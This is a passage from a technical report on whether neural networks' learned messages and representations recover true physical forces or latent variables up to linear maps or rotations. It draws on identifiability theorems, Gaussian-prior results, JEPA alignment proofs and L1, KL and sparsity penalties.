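Each body in these simulations is described by more than one number. The 2026 replication uses six, so a message could list all 83 products of up to three of them. The sums of these products over three senders determine all three states up to order, so a message of a hundred components has enough room to pass on everything about the other three bodies. For seven senders, the same construction needs all 1,715 products of up to seven numbers. Smaller encodings exist in theory. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) cites a width of 2N(D + 1) + 1 for N elements with D numbers each, which is 43 for three senders and 99 for seven, just within the hundred components of the 2020 networks. The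 paper also cautions that one construction in this literature has no guarantee of a continuous decoder, which a node function would need.

These results concern what a network could represent, and training may never find such an encoding. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes one analysis in which networks that sum over a set need exponentially large width for certain functions, so an encoding may exist but be impractical. Still, the results mean that even perfect predictions for a fixed number of bodies don't prove that a wide message contains forces.

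Requiring the network to be accurate for every number of bodies would rule out much of this. As more messages are added together, their sums fill the whole space that the messages span, and the additivity argument applies to that space. The force then has to be a linear function of the message, however wide the message is, but the message still need not be a linear function of the force. If only two combinations of a hundred components affect the prediction, the other 98 can carry the sender's mass, its velocity or anything else the node function ignores, so single components may not resemble a force at all. A fit from the whole message to the forces would still detect the force.

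### What the penalties would have to add

The proof covers the bottleneck because a bottleneck fixes the message width in advance. With the L1 and KL penalties, Cranmer and colleagues aim to confine messages to the smallest vector space the computation needs, but they do not prove that training achieves this.

If a network trained with an L1 penalty ends with exactly as many active components as the force has, the argument applies to those components, and the inactive ones contribute at most a constant. With even one extra active component, the argument no longer holds. For a force with a single component, the message (s, s²) is a counterexample. The penalty is not guaranteed to remove the extra component, so a count of active components after training describes only the network in which they were counted.

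The proof assumes perfect predictions, which a network trained with the KL penalty cannot make because it samples its messages. Using the mean messages after training removes the noise, but training does not ensure that those means give exact predictions. A proof for this penalty has to start from the trade-off between prediction accuracy and KL divergence.

The argument also cannot show that the linear map is a rotation, because additivity does not constrain lengths. If the messages are 2f, or if one component is scaled ten times as much as the other, the node function can undo the scaling and the argument still holds.

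### Forces or accelerations

All the derivations above hold the receiver's state fixed. For a different state, the matrix and the offset may differ, so the full result is

m = A(v)⁻¹f + c(v).

Cranmer and colleagues call the node function linear "conditioned on" the receiver's state, but they drop this condition when they conclude that messages are linear transformations of the forces. The transformation could vary with the receiver's state. For example, the message function could rotate every force by an angle that depends on the receiver's speed, and the node function, which also receives that speed, could reverse the rotation. The messages would then be a perfect linear function of the forces for each receiver state, yet a single linear fit over all receivers could fail badly.

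The best-documented case is the receiver's mass. For a 1/r² attraction in three dimensions, the 2020 study recovered this formula from a bottleneck network:

(0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy) / r³.

The simulated force is proportional to m₁m₂, where m₁ is the receiver's mass. The formula contains only m₂, so it describes a component of the acceleration. The formulas for springs contain no mass. The spring messages are therefore forces, because a spring force in these simulations does not depend on mass, while the acceleration it causes is proportional to 1/m₁. A formula that Tan and colleagues recovered for charged particles contains both charges and no mass, so it also describes a force.

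None of these message formulas includes the receiver's mass. This leaves an acceleration for gravity and a force for springs and charges. A function of fewer variables is presumably easier to learn, but the networks did not move everything they could into the node function. The message formula still includes the receiver's charge, which multiplies every force on the receiver and could have been applied after the sum.

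Whether messages are compared with force or acceleration greatly affects a linear fit. The 2020 simulations draw masses from a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of mass. If the receiver's mass is independent of everything else, a message exactly equal to the acceleration would have an R² of only 1/e, or about 0.37, against the force. The study reports nearly perfect fits for gravity-like systems, but the formulas for those systems lack the receiver's mass. These results are hard to reconcile unless the comparison used force per unit of the receiver's mass, or the fits and the formulas came from different networks.

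A small change to the architecture, giving the node function only the pooled message and not the receiver's state, would force it to apply the same map for every receiver. With messages of the right width and enough overlap between receivers, the messages would then be accelerations up to one linear map and one offset. The message function would still have access to the receiver's state, so in principle the network would lose no accuracy. Without retraining, a researcher can partly achieve the same result by fitting messages separately within groups of receivers of nearly equal mass.

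### Pair forces that the motion does not reveal

The proof compares messages with "the true forces", but training provides only accelerations, which depend on the net force on each body. Four bodies in a plane form six pairs. If the members of each pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other, the pair forces have twelve independent components. The four net forces have eight components, but only six are independent because the net forces add up to zero. Many different sets of pair forces therefore produce the same accelerations at any single instant.

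*Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (Anwer, Riess and Hale, 2026) studies this problem for networks of interacting agents such as robots. Each edge compares the states of two agents and produces a force on both. The comparison can differ from edge to edge, and a structure called a sheaf records how each agent's state enters each comparison. A lemma in the paper states that two sets of edge forces are indistinguishable at the nodes exactly when their difference sums to zero at every node in every observed configuration. The number of independent differences of this kind is the dimension of the first sheaf cohomology. If all edges compare states in the same way, this dimension equals the number of independent loops in the graph times the number of components of the force. For four fully connected bodies in a plane, this gives 3 × 2 = 6, which are the six numbers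 missing above.

Their theorem adds that the data determine an otherwise unrestricted set of edge laws only if this dimension is zero. The smallest example where it is not zero is a triangle with the same constant force added to all three edges, directed around the loop. Every agent gains the force from one edge and loses it to the other, so its motion doesn't change. Anwer and colleagues simulated this with a constant of 0.6 on each edge. The largest difference between trajectories was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, while the squared error in the edge forces was 1.08, or three times 0.6². They then rotated how one end of each edge enters the comparison, which reduces the dimension to zero. The same constant now changed the trajectories by up to 0.76, so it could be detected from the data.

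This is less of a problem for graph networks because the force between two bodies depends only on those two. The hidden difference would have to keep cancelling while the displacements on different edges vary independently. With enough variety in the data, only constants can do that, so the hidden part is again an offset. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) gives a compatible condition for assigning a summed signal to its sources. If the sources are independent and each contribution depends on its own separate set of variables, the sum determines every contribution up to an additive constant. When contributions share variables, the split can be ambiguous even if the sources are independent. For example, if a third body altered the force between two others, its effect could belong to more than one message, and there would be no unique pair force to recover.

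Physical knowledge can remove the constant as well. If one law covers all pairs and forces are equal and opposite, swapping two bodies must reverse the force, so the constant must be zero because swapping would leave it unchanged. A graph network uses the same message function for all pairs, but this doesn't guarantee that the message from body 1 to body 2 is the opposite of the message from 2 to 1. Imposing that rule would exclude messages that carry gravitational accelerations, because two bodies of different mass accelerate by different amounts.

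Varied data matter even when the form of the law is known. In another experiment, Anwer and colleagues assumed a force law with three unknown coefficients and estimated them from trajectories on the triangle. With varied starting positions and exact measurements, the relative error in the coefficients was about 2 × 10⁻¹². With a narrow range of starting positions, it rose to 0.17, although the simulated trajectories still matched to within 10⁻⁸. When they also added slight noise and estimated velocities from successive positions, the average coefficient error reached 8.4, while trajectory errors were only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A similar problem could arise with messages if the bodies in the training set stay within a narrow range of distances. The pooled messages would then cover too small a region to determine the linear map reliably, and the prediction error would not reveal this.

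Anwer and colleagues also assume that everything happening at the nodes except the edge forces is known and can be subtracted from the data. They describe recovering the edge and node laws together as an open problem. Training a graph network poses this harder problem because the message and node functions are learned at the same time. The receiver-dependent map A(v) arises from the freedom to choose both functions.

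## Proofs about Gaussian priors: recovery up to rotation

The proof from summation shows recovery only up to a linear map. A fixed Gaussian prior might narrow this to a rotation, because a standard Gaussian has the same spread in every direction and stretching it would change that. However, most known results for a prior alone are negative. A 2026 proof shows recovery up to rotation, but it combines a Gaussian constraint with a second training task that graph networks don't have.

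### Matching a distribution is not enough

Suppose two latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, and a network has learned a representation with exactly that distribution. The representation could be the latent variables themselves or the latent variables rotated by 45 degrees, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. Zheng and colleagues point out that no criterion based only on the distribution can detect such a rotation, so methods that separate individual latent variables, such as their DSReg, need other information.

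Maps that distort the latent variables much more than a rotation can also leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged. Klindt and colleagues use a spiral that turns each point around the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. The point (0.5, 0) makes a quarter turn to (0, 0.5), the point (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0), and the point (2, 0) makes a full turn. The map preserves areas and each point's distance from the origin, so the result is again a standard Gaussian. But a linear fit between the latent variables and their transformed values would explain only about 1% of the variance. A representation can therefore match the prior perfectly and still be no better than the first row of the ladder, an arbitrary invertible map.

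Other distributions have the same problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged and make every new component depend on every original variable. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each value to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. It takes (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), then to (0.91, 0.91), then to (0.82, 0.82). The new components are still independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both original variables.

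The mixed variables can generate exactly the same data as the original ones, because the generating function can undo the mixing first. A method that receives only the data therefore can't distinguish them. Locatello and colleagues note that Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the task of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture. The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. It doesn't rule out success on data with helpful structure, but success requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

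Fixing the prior still removes some freedom. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models of yes-or-no responses, such as answers to test questions, in which a known function turns a weighted sum of hidden abilities into the probability of a "yes". If the abilities are Gaussian, the weights are determined up to a linear map and an offset. If their distribution is unknown, then for almost every choice of weights, a change in the distribution can exactly cancel a small change in the weights. As the number of questions grows, this ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of that number, so it may matter little in practice. But this model excludes spirals because it assumes that the function from abilities to responses is known apart from its weights. A Gaussian prior cannot exclude them when that function is unknown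 and nonlinear.

### The comparison of regularized autoencoders

Before this theorem, researchers had tried to separate latent variables by training variational autoencoders with stronger or modified penalties. One method, β-VAE, multiplies the KL penalty by a chosen factor. Others penalize statistical dependence between the components or a mismatch between their overall distribution and the prior. Locatello and colleagues compared six such methods on seven image data sets with known factors of variation. They trained more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent components, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They used six scores to measure disentanglement, which roughly means that each factor has its own component.

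The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one. Quantities that can be measured without knowing the true factors, such as the reconstruction error or the KL penalty, did not reliably predict which runs were good. Settings chosen by their score on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set, but in only 59.3% on a different one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up, adds that whether a representation counts as disentangled can depend on the score used.

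As the penalty grew stronger, the sampled codes generally became less correlated with one another, but their means became more correlated. The clear exception was a method that penalizes correlations between the means. Tan and colleagues use the means as messages after training, so the messages a researcher reads may not match the prior well even if the sampled messages do.

Disentanglement is close to the last row of the ladder, and a representation that matches the true factors up to a rotation could score badly on it. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that these penalties do not reliably find the right axes, but it did not test whether they recover the factors up to a rotation.

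### Adding a second view

A spiral and the true latent variables fit a Gaussian prior equally well, but pairs of related observations can help distinguish them. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from such pairs, for example two nearby frames of a video. In the simplest version, an encoder network turns each observation into a representation, and training adjusts the encoder until both members of a pair have similar representations. An encoder that returned the same vector for every input would achieve this perfectly but learn nothing, so training also has to prevent this collapse.

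LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects the representations onto random directions and tests whether the values along each direction look Gaussian (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026, *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*). An older penalty, VICReg, constrains only variances and covariances.

For their theorem, Klindt and colleagues assume that the world has N latent variables z, all independent standard Gaussians, and that an unknown function turns them into an observation. In the second view, the latent variables have moved to

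z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The factor in front of η keeps the variance at 1. Let h(z) be the representation that the encoder produces when the latent variables are z. Training minimizes the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z), under the condition that h(z) is a standard Gaussian with N components.

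The theorem states that this distance is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and equals this bound only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The proof doesn't require h to be smooth or even invertible. At the minimum, the representation also changes from one view to the next by the same rule as the latent variables.

### Why nonlinearity lowers the correlation

If a component of the representation has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared difference between its values in the two views is 2 minus twice their correlation. Minimizing this difference therefore means finding the functions of z whose values are most correlated between the views.

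Take a single latent variable. The linear function z has correlation ρ. For the quadratic function z² − 1, averaging over the noise in the second view gives

ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is ρ². The cubic function z³ − 3z has correlation ρ³. These are the first three Hermite polynomials after the constant, a family with one member for each degree, and the pattern continues. Any function of z with finite variance is a weighted sum of them, and members of different degree are uncorrelated, both within a view and between views. With several latent variables, products of Hermite polynomials take their place and the degrees add up. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a component's variance at each degree, then

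correlation = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so the correlation is a weighted average of ρ and its powers. It equals ρ only if all the variance is at degree 1, which makes the component linear.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a component's variance is nine-tenths linear and one-tenth quadratic. Its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, compared with 0.9 for a linear component, and its squared distance rises from 0.2 to 0.218. Only about 1% of the spiral's variance is at degree 1, and none is at degree 2 because opposite inputs give opposite outputs. Its correlation is therefore at most about 0.73, so the alignment task rules it out even though it fits the prior exactly.

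Each component is now a weighted sum of the latent variables. Since its variance is 1, the squares of its weights add up to 1. Since different components are uncorrelated, their weight vectors are perpendicular. The matrix of weights is therefore a rotation or reflection.

This last step uses only the variances and covariances of the representation, so VICReg's weaker constraint would be enough, as Klindt and colleagues point out. The proof still requires the latent variables in the world to be Gaussian. The researchers also checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, although they assumed some standard results, including the rule for the powers of ρ.

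The proof also depends on how the latent variables move. Klindt and colleagues give a counterexample in which values between −1 and 1 change sign before the noise is added, while values outside that range do not. The variables remain Gaussian, but the rule for the powers of ρ no longer applies.

Recovery can also fail when latent variables change at different speeds. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.95 between views and a fast one has 0.85. The square of the slow variable then has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, which is still higher than 0.85. If only variances and covariances are constrained, a two-component representation does best by encoding the slow variable and its square and leaving out the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution when they trained encoders on latent variables with different speeds.

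### Gaussian latents as the only case

A second theorem proves the converse. Suppose the latent variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change between views by a function of their current value plus independent noise. If every optimal representation whose components are uncorrelated and have variance 1 is linear, the latent variables must be Gaussian.

The proof works in continuous time, where the functions that stay most correlated solve a differential equation. If the function z itself is a solution, the equation reduces to

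K · (log p)′ = −λz,

where p is the density of the latent variable, K the strength of the noise and λ the rate at which the function loses its correlation. The slope of log p is then proportional to −z, so log p is a downward parabola and p is a Gaussian. For other distributions whose tails are light enough, the most correlated function of a single variable is curved but still monotonic. It preserves the order of the values and distorts the distances between them.

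The Gaussian is the only distribution that guarantees linear recovery in the 2026 theorem, even though it is also the only one for which linear independent component analysis fails to separate the sources. Separation fails because a rotation of a Gaussian is undetectable. The two results are compatible because the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a rotation, which does not require separating the variables.

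Klindt and colleagues give another proof, which applies to smooth invertible encoders and very small differences between views. Among representations with exactly the same distribution as the latent variables, Gaussian or not, the best one preserves all distances. A non-Gaussian prior could therefore also work, but only if it matched the distribution of the latent variables, which is usually unknown because they are unobserved.

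### How errors grow

Training never reaches the minimum exactly. Let δ be the amount by which the squared distance exceeds the lowest value possible for a linear representation with the same total variance. Let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of the representation is from the identity matrix. For a representation with mean zero, Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

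average of |h(z) − Qz|² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

D limits how much of the representation's variance can be nonlinear, and the second term limits how far its linear part can be from a rotation. In the example with one component and ρ = 0.9, the excess δ was 0.018, so D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, which is exactly the share of the variance that was quadratic. Because the variance is correct, ε is 0 and the bound is 0.11. The actual error is 0.103, so the bound is nearly tight here.

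With ρ = 0.99, the same excess would give a bound of about 1.7, which is useless because a representation that is always zero has an error of only 1. When the views are nearly identical, nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly, so training has to come much closer to the minimum for the bound to be informative.

### Tests in up to 4,096 dimensions

Klindt and colleagues tested recovery in simulations that satisfied the assumptions, using a random nonlinear network to mix between 2 and 4,096 latent variables. With up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear fit from the learned representation to the latent variables had an R² above 0.999 for both SIGReg and VICReg. With 4,096, the R² for SIGReg fell to 0.66 because a batch of 256 examples is too small to estimate the covariance of so many components. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994.

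These conditions were favourable because the encoder had the architecture of the inverse of the mixing network, so it could represent a perfect solution. The mixing was also fairly mild, since a linear fit from the raw observations already had an R² of 0.73 to 0.78. With an ordinary multilayer network as the encoder, R² was still 0.987 for eight latent variables and 0.985 for two variables mixed by the spiral. The spiral is the harder test because its observations already have the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg rewards.

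Recovery depended on the weight of the Gaussian penalty. In a grid of 189 training runs, a weight of 0.5 gave an R² near zero at every value of ρ, although the covariance of the representation was almost exactly right. The encoder had learned to produce Gaussian outputs with no linear relation to the latent variables. This is the clearest experimental sign that the prior does not identify anything by itself. A weight below 0.0001 was too small for good recovery.

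To test the second theorem, Klindt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian latent variables with variables from a family of distributions ranging from heavy-tailed to flat. Recovery was best with Gaussian latents for every penalty they tried. VICReg lost accuracy quickly as the tails became heavier than Gaussian, while SIGReg, which regularizes toward a full Gaussian, stayed accurate over a wider range, including some distributions that the theorem does not cover.

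A further test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles were sampled from a Gaussian, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from the arm's movements under a trained controller, a linear fit from the angles to the representation never had an R² above 0.5. In the best of these runs, a linear fit from the representation to the angles had an R² of 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other, so much of the information was present in a distorted form. The drop can't be attributed to the non-Gaussian distribution alone, because the controller's movements also violated other assumptions: the joints moved at different speeds and some angles wrapped around.

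### When the representation has the wrong width

The theorem assumes that the representation has as many components as there are latent variables. Klindt and colleagues tested other widths with eight latent variables:

| Components in the representation | R² for the latent variables | Effective number of components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 7.99 |
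| 16 | 0.99 | 7.99 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 7.71 |

The last column is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of components when all of them vary equally and independently. A representation that was too narrow kept as many latent dimensions as it could hold, nearly undistorted, and dropped the rest. In one that was too wide, the surplus dimensions collapsed.

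With the spiral and two latent variables, the surplus components encoded nonlinear functions of the two variables instead of collapsing. A linear map from the representation still recovered the latent variables with an R² of at least 0.93, but the linear fit from the latent variables to the representation fell from 0.985 to between 0.61 and 0.73. In both experiments, the effective number of components matched the actual number up to the correct width and fell below it at larger widths. A researcher could therefore find the correct width without knowing the latent variables, by widening the representation until the effective number falls below the actual number.

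### What transfers to messages

LeJEPA constrains the distribution of the representation over all inputs, whereas the KL penalty of Cranmer and colleagues applies to each message separately. Averaged over all messages, the KL penalty equals the information that a message carries about its input plus the divergence between the overall distribution of sampled messages and the prior. Only the divergence term resembles the condition in the theorem.

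The penalty on the component described earlier was 2.3 nats at the scale that minimized it. If the component's means are Gaussian, its overall distribution at that scale is exactly the prior, so the second part of the penalty is zero and the full 2.3 nats penalize information. LeJEPA's constraint does not penalize information, and a noiseless copy of the latent variables satisfies it fully.

The training task also differs. A graph network learns from accelerations at single instants, and its loss does not compare a message with a second view of the same pair of bodies. Using the random shifts of the training data to create second views would not help, because shifting all bodies together leaves every separation unchanged. Any function of the separation, however nonlinear, would then agree perfectly between the two views. In the theorem's notation, ρ would be 1, so every degree would have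 the same correlation and alignment would favour none of them.

Forces also fit a Gaussian prior poorly. Under 1/r² attraction, close encounters produce rare, very strong forces. The two components of a force depend on the same distance, so they tend to be large together and are not independent. An invertible linear function of a non-Gaussian vector is never Gaussian, so a message cannot be such a function of the force and also match the prior. Summing the messages pushes them towards being linear in the forces, but the KL penalty pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution and could therefore make them less like forces, even without the noise it adds.

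The theorem does suggest how a prior could help. In its proof, the alignment task makes the representation linear, and the constraint on variances and covariances then makes that linear map a rotation. For messages of the right width, summing them could similarly make them linear in the force. Suppose each message is Af + c, where f is the force, A an invertible matrix and c an offset. If the simulation has no preferred direction, the components of the force are uncorrelated and have the same variance, s². Requiring the message components to be uncorrelated with variance 1 then means sA must be a rotation or reflection. The messages would be forces in another frame, multiplied by one known factor, so a researcher could compare their strengths.

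No published proof shows that training with the KL penalty leads there. The noise in the messages invalidates the summation argument, and the penalty trades off the shape of the distribution against prediction error. A constraint on variances and covariances would also fail to rule out a rotation that varies with the receiver's speed, because such a rotation can leave both unchanged. This is the spiral problem with the receiver's speed in place of the distance from the origin.

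Applying SIGReg or VICReg to all the messages in a batch, while allowing each message to be noiseless, would match the theorem more closely. The messages would still need the right number of components, because requiring unit variance in a hundred of them would encourage the network to fill the spare ones with masses, velocities or nonlinear functions of the force. VICReg might suit forces better than SIGReg, since it does not require a Gaussian distribution. Neither Cranmer and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues trained a network this way.

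## Which penalties can remove the remaining rotation

If a message equals the force up to a rotation, each of its components mixes the horizontal and vertical forces. The message still predicts as well as the force itself, because the node function can undo the rotation, so only a penalty can favor one rotation over another.

A penalty can distinguish two rotations only if rotating the messages changes its value. Rotation doesn't change lengths, distances or the density of a standard Gaussian, but it does change the sum of absolute values, which L1 penalizes. For example, the sum is 7 for the force (3, 4), 6.2 if a rotation turns it into (−1.4, 4.8), and 5 if another turns it into (5, 0). But training averages the penalty over many messages, and a rotation that lowers the sum for one force raises it for another. If forces point equally often in all directions, these changes cancel. A penalty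 can therefore single out particular axes only if it depends on the axes and the data differ between directions.

### What the L1 penalty does to forces

Cranmer and colleagues expected messages to be rotations of the forces, but their proof shows only that they are linear maps of the forces. The L1 penalty could close part of this gap. The following derivation is this report's own and appears in neither their study nor the replication by Tan and colleagues. It assumes that each message is already a linear function Af of the force f, with as many active components as the force has.

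One component of such a message is a·f = |a| |f| cos θ, where a is the component's coefficient vector (a row of A) and θ is the angle between a and the force. Suppose that forces of every strength point in all directions equally often. The average of |cos θ| is then 2/π, or about 0.64, in a plane and 1/2 in space, wherever a points. The expected L1 cost of the component is

0.01 × (average of |cos θ|) × (average strength of the force) × |a|,

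so it depends only on the length of a. The cost of the whole message is proportional to the sum of the lengths of its coefficient vectors.

Fixing the determinant of A puts a lower bound on the sum of the lengths of its coefficient vectors. In two dimensions, the absolute value of the determinant, D, is the area of the parallelogram that the vectors span, |a₁||a₂| sin φ, where φ is the angle between them. The product of the lengths is therefore at least D, and equals D only when the vectors are perpendicular. For a given product, the sum of the lengths is smallest when they are equal, so the sum is at least 2√D. Only perpendicular vectors of length √D reach this minimum, which means A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by √D. In three dimensions, the same argument with Hadamard's inequality in place of the area formula gives a minimum of 3·D^(1/3), again only for a scaled rotation or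 reflection.

Here are four maps with determinant 1:

| Message | Lengths of the coefficient vectors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (2Fx + Fy, Fx + Fy) | 2.24 and 1.41 | 3.65 |
| (2Fx, ½Fy) | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.6Fx − 0.8Fy, 0.8Fx + 0.6Fy) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (−Fy, Fx) | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Under these assumptions, the L1 penalty favours a rotation over a general linear map, but it has the same value for every rotation. It therefore doesn't prevent the rotation from varying with the receiver's speed.

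A similar calculation applies when the message has more components than the force. Suppose a message has 100 components and always has the same length as the two-dimensional force it carries. The squared lengths of its coefficient vectors then add up to 2, and none of the vectors is longer than 1. A length strictly between 0 and 1 is larger than its square, so the sum of the lengths is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if two vectors have length 1 and the other 98 are zero. Spreading the force over three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, would give a sum of about 2.45.

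If the data are not distributed equally in all directions, minimizing the L1 penalty can determine the axes, though not always the right ones. For forces that act only horizontally or vertically, turning the message by 45 degrees multiplies the penalty by √2, so minimizing it recovers the true axes. For two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the absolute values average 0.5 each, for a total of 1. A 45-degree turn lowers that total to 0.94, so minimizing the penalty produces mixtures of the two variables.

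### The fixed determinant is the weak point

The loss doesn't hold the determinant fixed, so the sum of the lengths falls fastest when each coefficient vector shortens along its own direction, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. Shortening two unequal vectors by the same amount also increases the ratio of the longer length to the shorter. The L1 penalty by itself therefore doesn't push a general linear map toward a rotation, and that push has to come from whatever stops the messages from shrinking.

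Perhaps the weight penalty stops them. To read the message Af, the node function has to multiply the weights it would apply to f by A⁻¹. If those original weights treat all directions alike, the penalty on the new weights is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of A⁻¹. For a given determinant, this sum, like the L1 penalty, is smallest when A is a scaled rotation or reflection. The total of the two penalties is therefore also smallest for such an A, whatever the determinant.

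This makes the argument valid at the exact minimum of the loss, but not for networks trained in practice. Training seems to end long before the weight penalty limits the scale of the messages, so there is little reason to assume that the same weak penalty has already made the components' coefficient vectors perpendicular. The published R² values can't settle this, because all four maps in the table would score 1. One could test it by checking whether the fitted coefficient vectors of two components from the same network are equally long and perpendicular.

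### Principal directions under the KL penalty

A standard Gaussian prior has no preferred axes, but a network trained with the KL penalty adds noise to each component separately, so the penalty depends on the choice of axes. Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that this makes variational autoencoders favour principal directions. The first principal direction is the one along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

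A linear example shows why. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and a code with two standard Gaussian components has to reproduce the data. A unit change in component i moves the reconstruction by a vector wᵢ, so noise with standard deviation σᵢ adds σᵢ²|wᵢ|² to the squared error. When the noise is small, the KL penalty for the component is about −log σᵢ plus a constant. For a given total error, the total penalty is lowest when both components contribute equally to the error, which makes σᵢ inversely proportional to |wᵢ|. The total penalty then depends on log(|w₁||w₂|).

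If the components follow the principal directions, the lengths are 3 and 1 and their product is 3. If the code is turned by 45 degrees, both lengths are √5 and the product is 5. The turned code reproduces the data equally well but costs log(5/3), or 0.51 nats more. With a standard deviation of 2 in both directions, the lengths are 2 and 2 for every rotation, the product is always 4, and the penalty has nothing to choose between. Principal directions are undefined in this case because no direction varies more than another. (The preference would also vanish if the network could correlate the noise of different components, since it could then turn the noise along with the code.)

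Forces in a simulation without a preferred direction have equal variance along every axis, so the KL penalty can't choose axes for them either. It is still lower for a rotation than for an oblique map, even without a fixed determinant, because the prior sets the scale of each component. Let aᵢ be the coefficient vector of component i, and wᵢ the vector by which a unit change in that component moves the recovered force. With small noise and squared errors, the penalty exceeds that of a rotation by the sum of log(|aᵢ||wᵢ|), which is zero only if the coefficient vectors are perpendicular. For the message (2Fx + Fy, Fx + Fy), the excess is 2.3 nats. This calculation, also made for this report, assumes that messages are linear in the force. The mismatch between forces and a Gaussian prior suggests that the KL penalty may itself make them nonlinear.

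When observations depend nonlinearly on the latent variables, the vectors wᵢ change from point to point. They are the columns of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how the observation responds to a small change in each latent variable. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) make perpendicular columns part of the definition of a meaningful factor. They prove that the data then determine the latent variables, up to their order and a relabelling of each one's scale, if the variables are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and a further technical condition on how the columns turn from point to point holds. They call the assumption of perpendicular columns a local, nonlinear analogue of principal component analysis, and cite work showing that training variational autoencoders encourages it.

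The exception for Gaussians is the equal-variance case again. If two independent standard Gaussians act on an observation along perpendicular directions with equal strength, rotating them leaves them independent and their directions perpendicular. Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. The impossibility result allows for additional assumptions such as perpendicular columns, which need to be checked for each kind of data.

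### Sparse influence between latent variables

Another approach leaves the representation dense and counts how many things each of its components affects or depends on. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) applies this to sequences in which the latent variables at one time step depend on those at earlier steps. Its graph has an arrow from one latent variable to another if the first influences the next value of the second. Known outside inputs, called actions, can also have arrows to the latent variables.

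Their example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, described by three horizontal positions. The tree's next position depends only on its current one. The robot's depends on its own position, the tree's (because the two can collide) and a remote control. The ball's depends on all three positions. Drawing an arrow for each dependency gives six arrows between positions and one from the remote control.

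If we replace the tree and robot positions with their sum and difference, each new variable depends on both old positions and on the remote control, so the two together need six arrows instead of four. The ball still needs three, so the total rises from seven to nine. Mixing raises the count because a mixture depends on everything that influences any variable in it.

The theorem assumes that the observation is an invertible smooth function of the latent variables, plus noise, and that the latent variables are independent of one another given the past. The learned model must reproduce the data distribution exactly, and its graph can have no more arrows than the true graph. The two most important conditions concern the influences between variables and the pattern of arrows. The influences must vary enough that a mixture of the variables cannot make any influence cancel. Each latent variable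 must also be the only common member of some collection of parent sets and child sets. In the example, the tree's only parent is itself, the ball's only child is itself, and the robot is the only variable that is both a parent and a child of the robot. Under these conditions, for a Gaussian model with fixed variance, each learned component equals one true variable up to scale, offset and order.

Lachapelle and colleagues show that the condition on parents and children always holds, even without actions, if every variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other. If every variable also influences all the others, they all have the same parents and the condition fails.

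They tested the idea on four kinds of simulated data, each with 10 latent variables that a random neural network turned into 20 observed ones. A variational autoencoder learned the latent variables and the graph together, with a penalty on the expected number of arrows. Without the penalty, it separated the variables about as well as methods that learn no graph. Most of those methods recovered the latent variables well up to a linear map but left them mixed. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder separated them clearly better in all four cases. A penalty that is too weak leaves extra arrows, and one that is too strong deletes real arrows. They chose the strength without using the true variables, after excluding graphs with fewer than 10 arrows, which cannot meet the condition. The penalty still helped, though less, on most data that violated an assumption.

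### Sparse tasks

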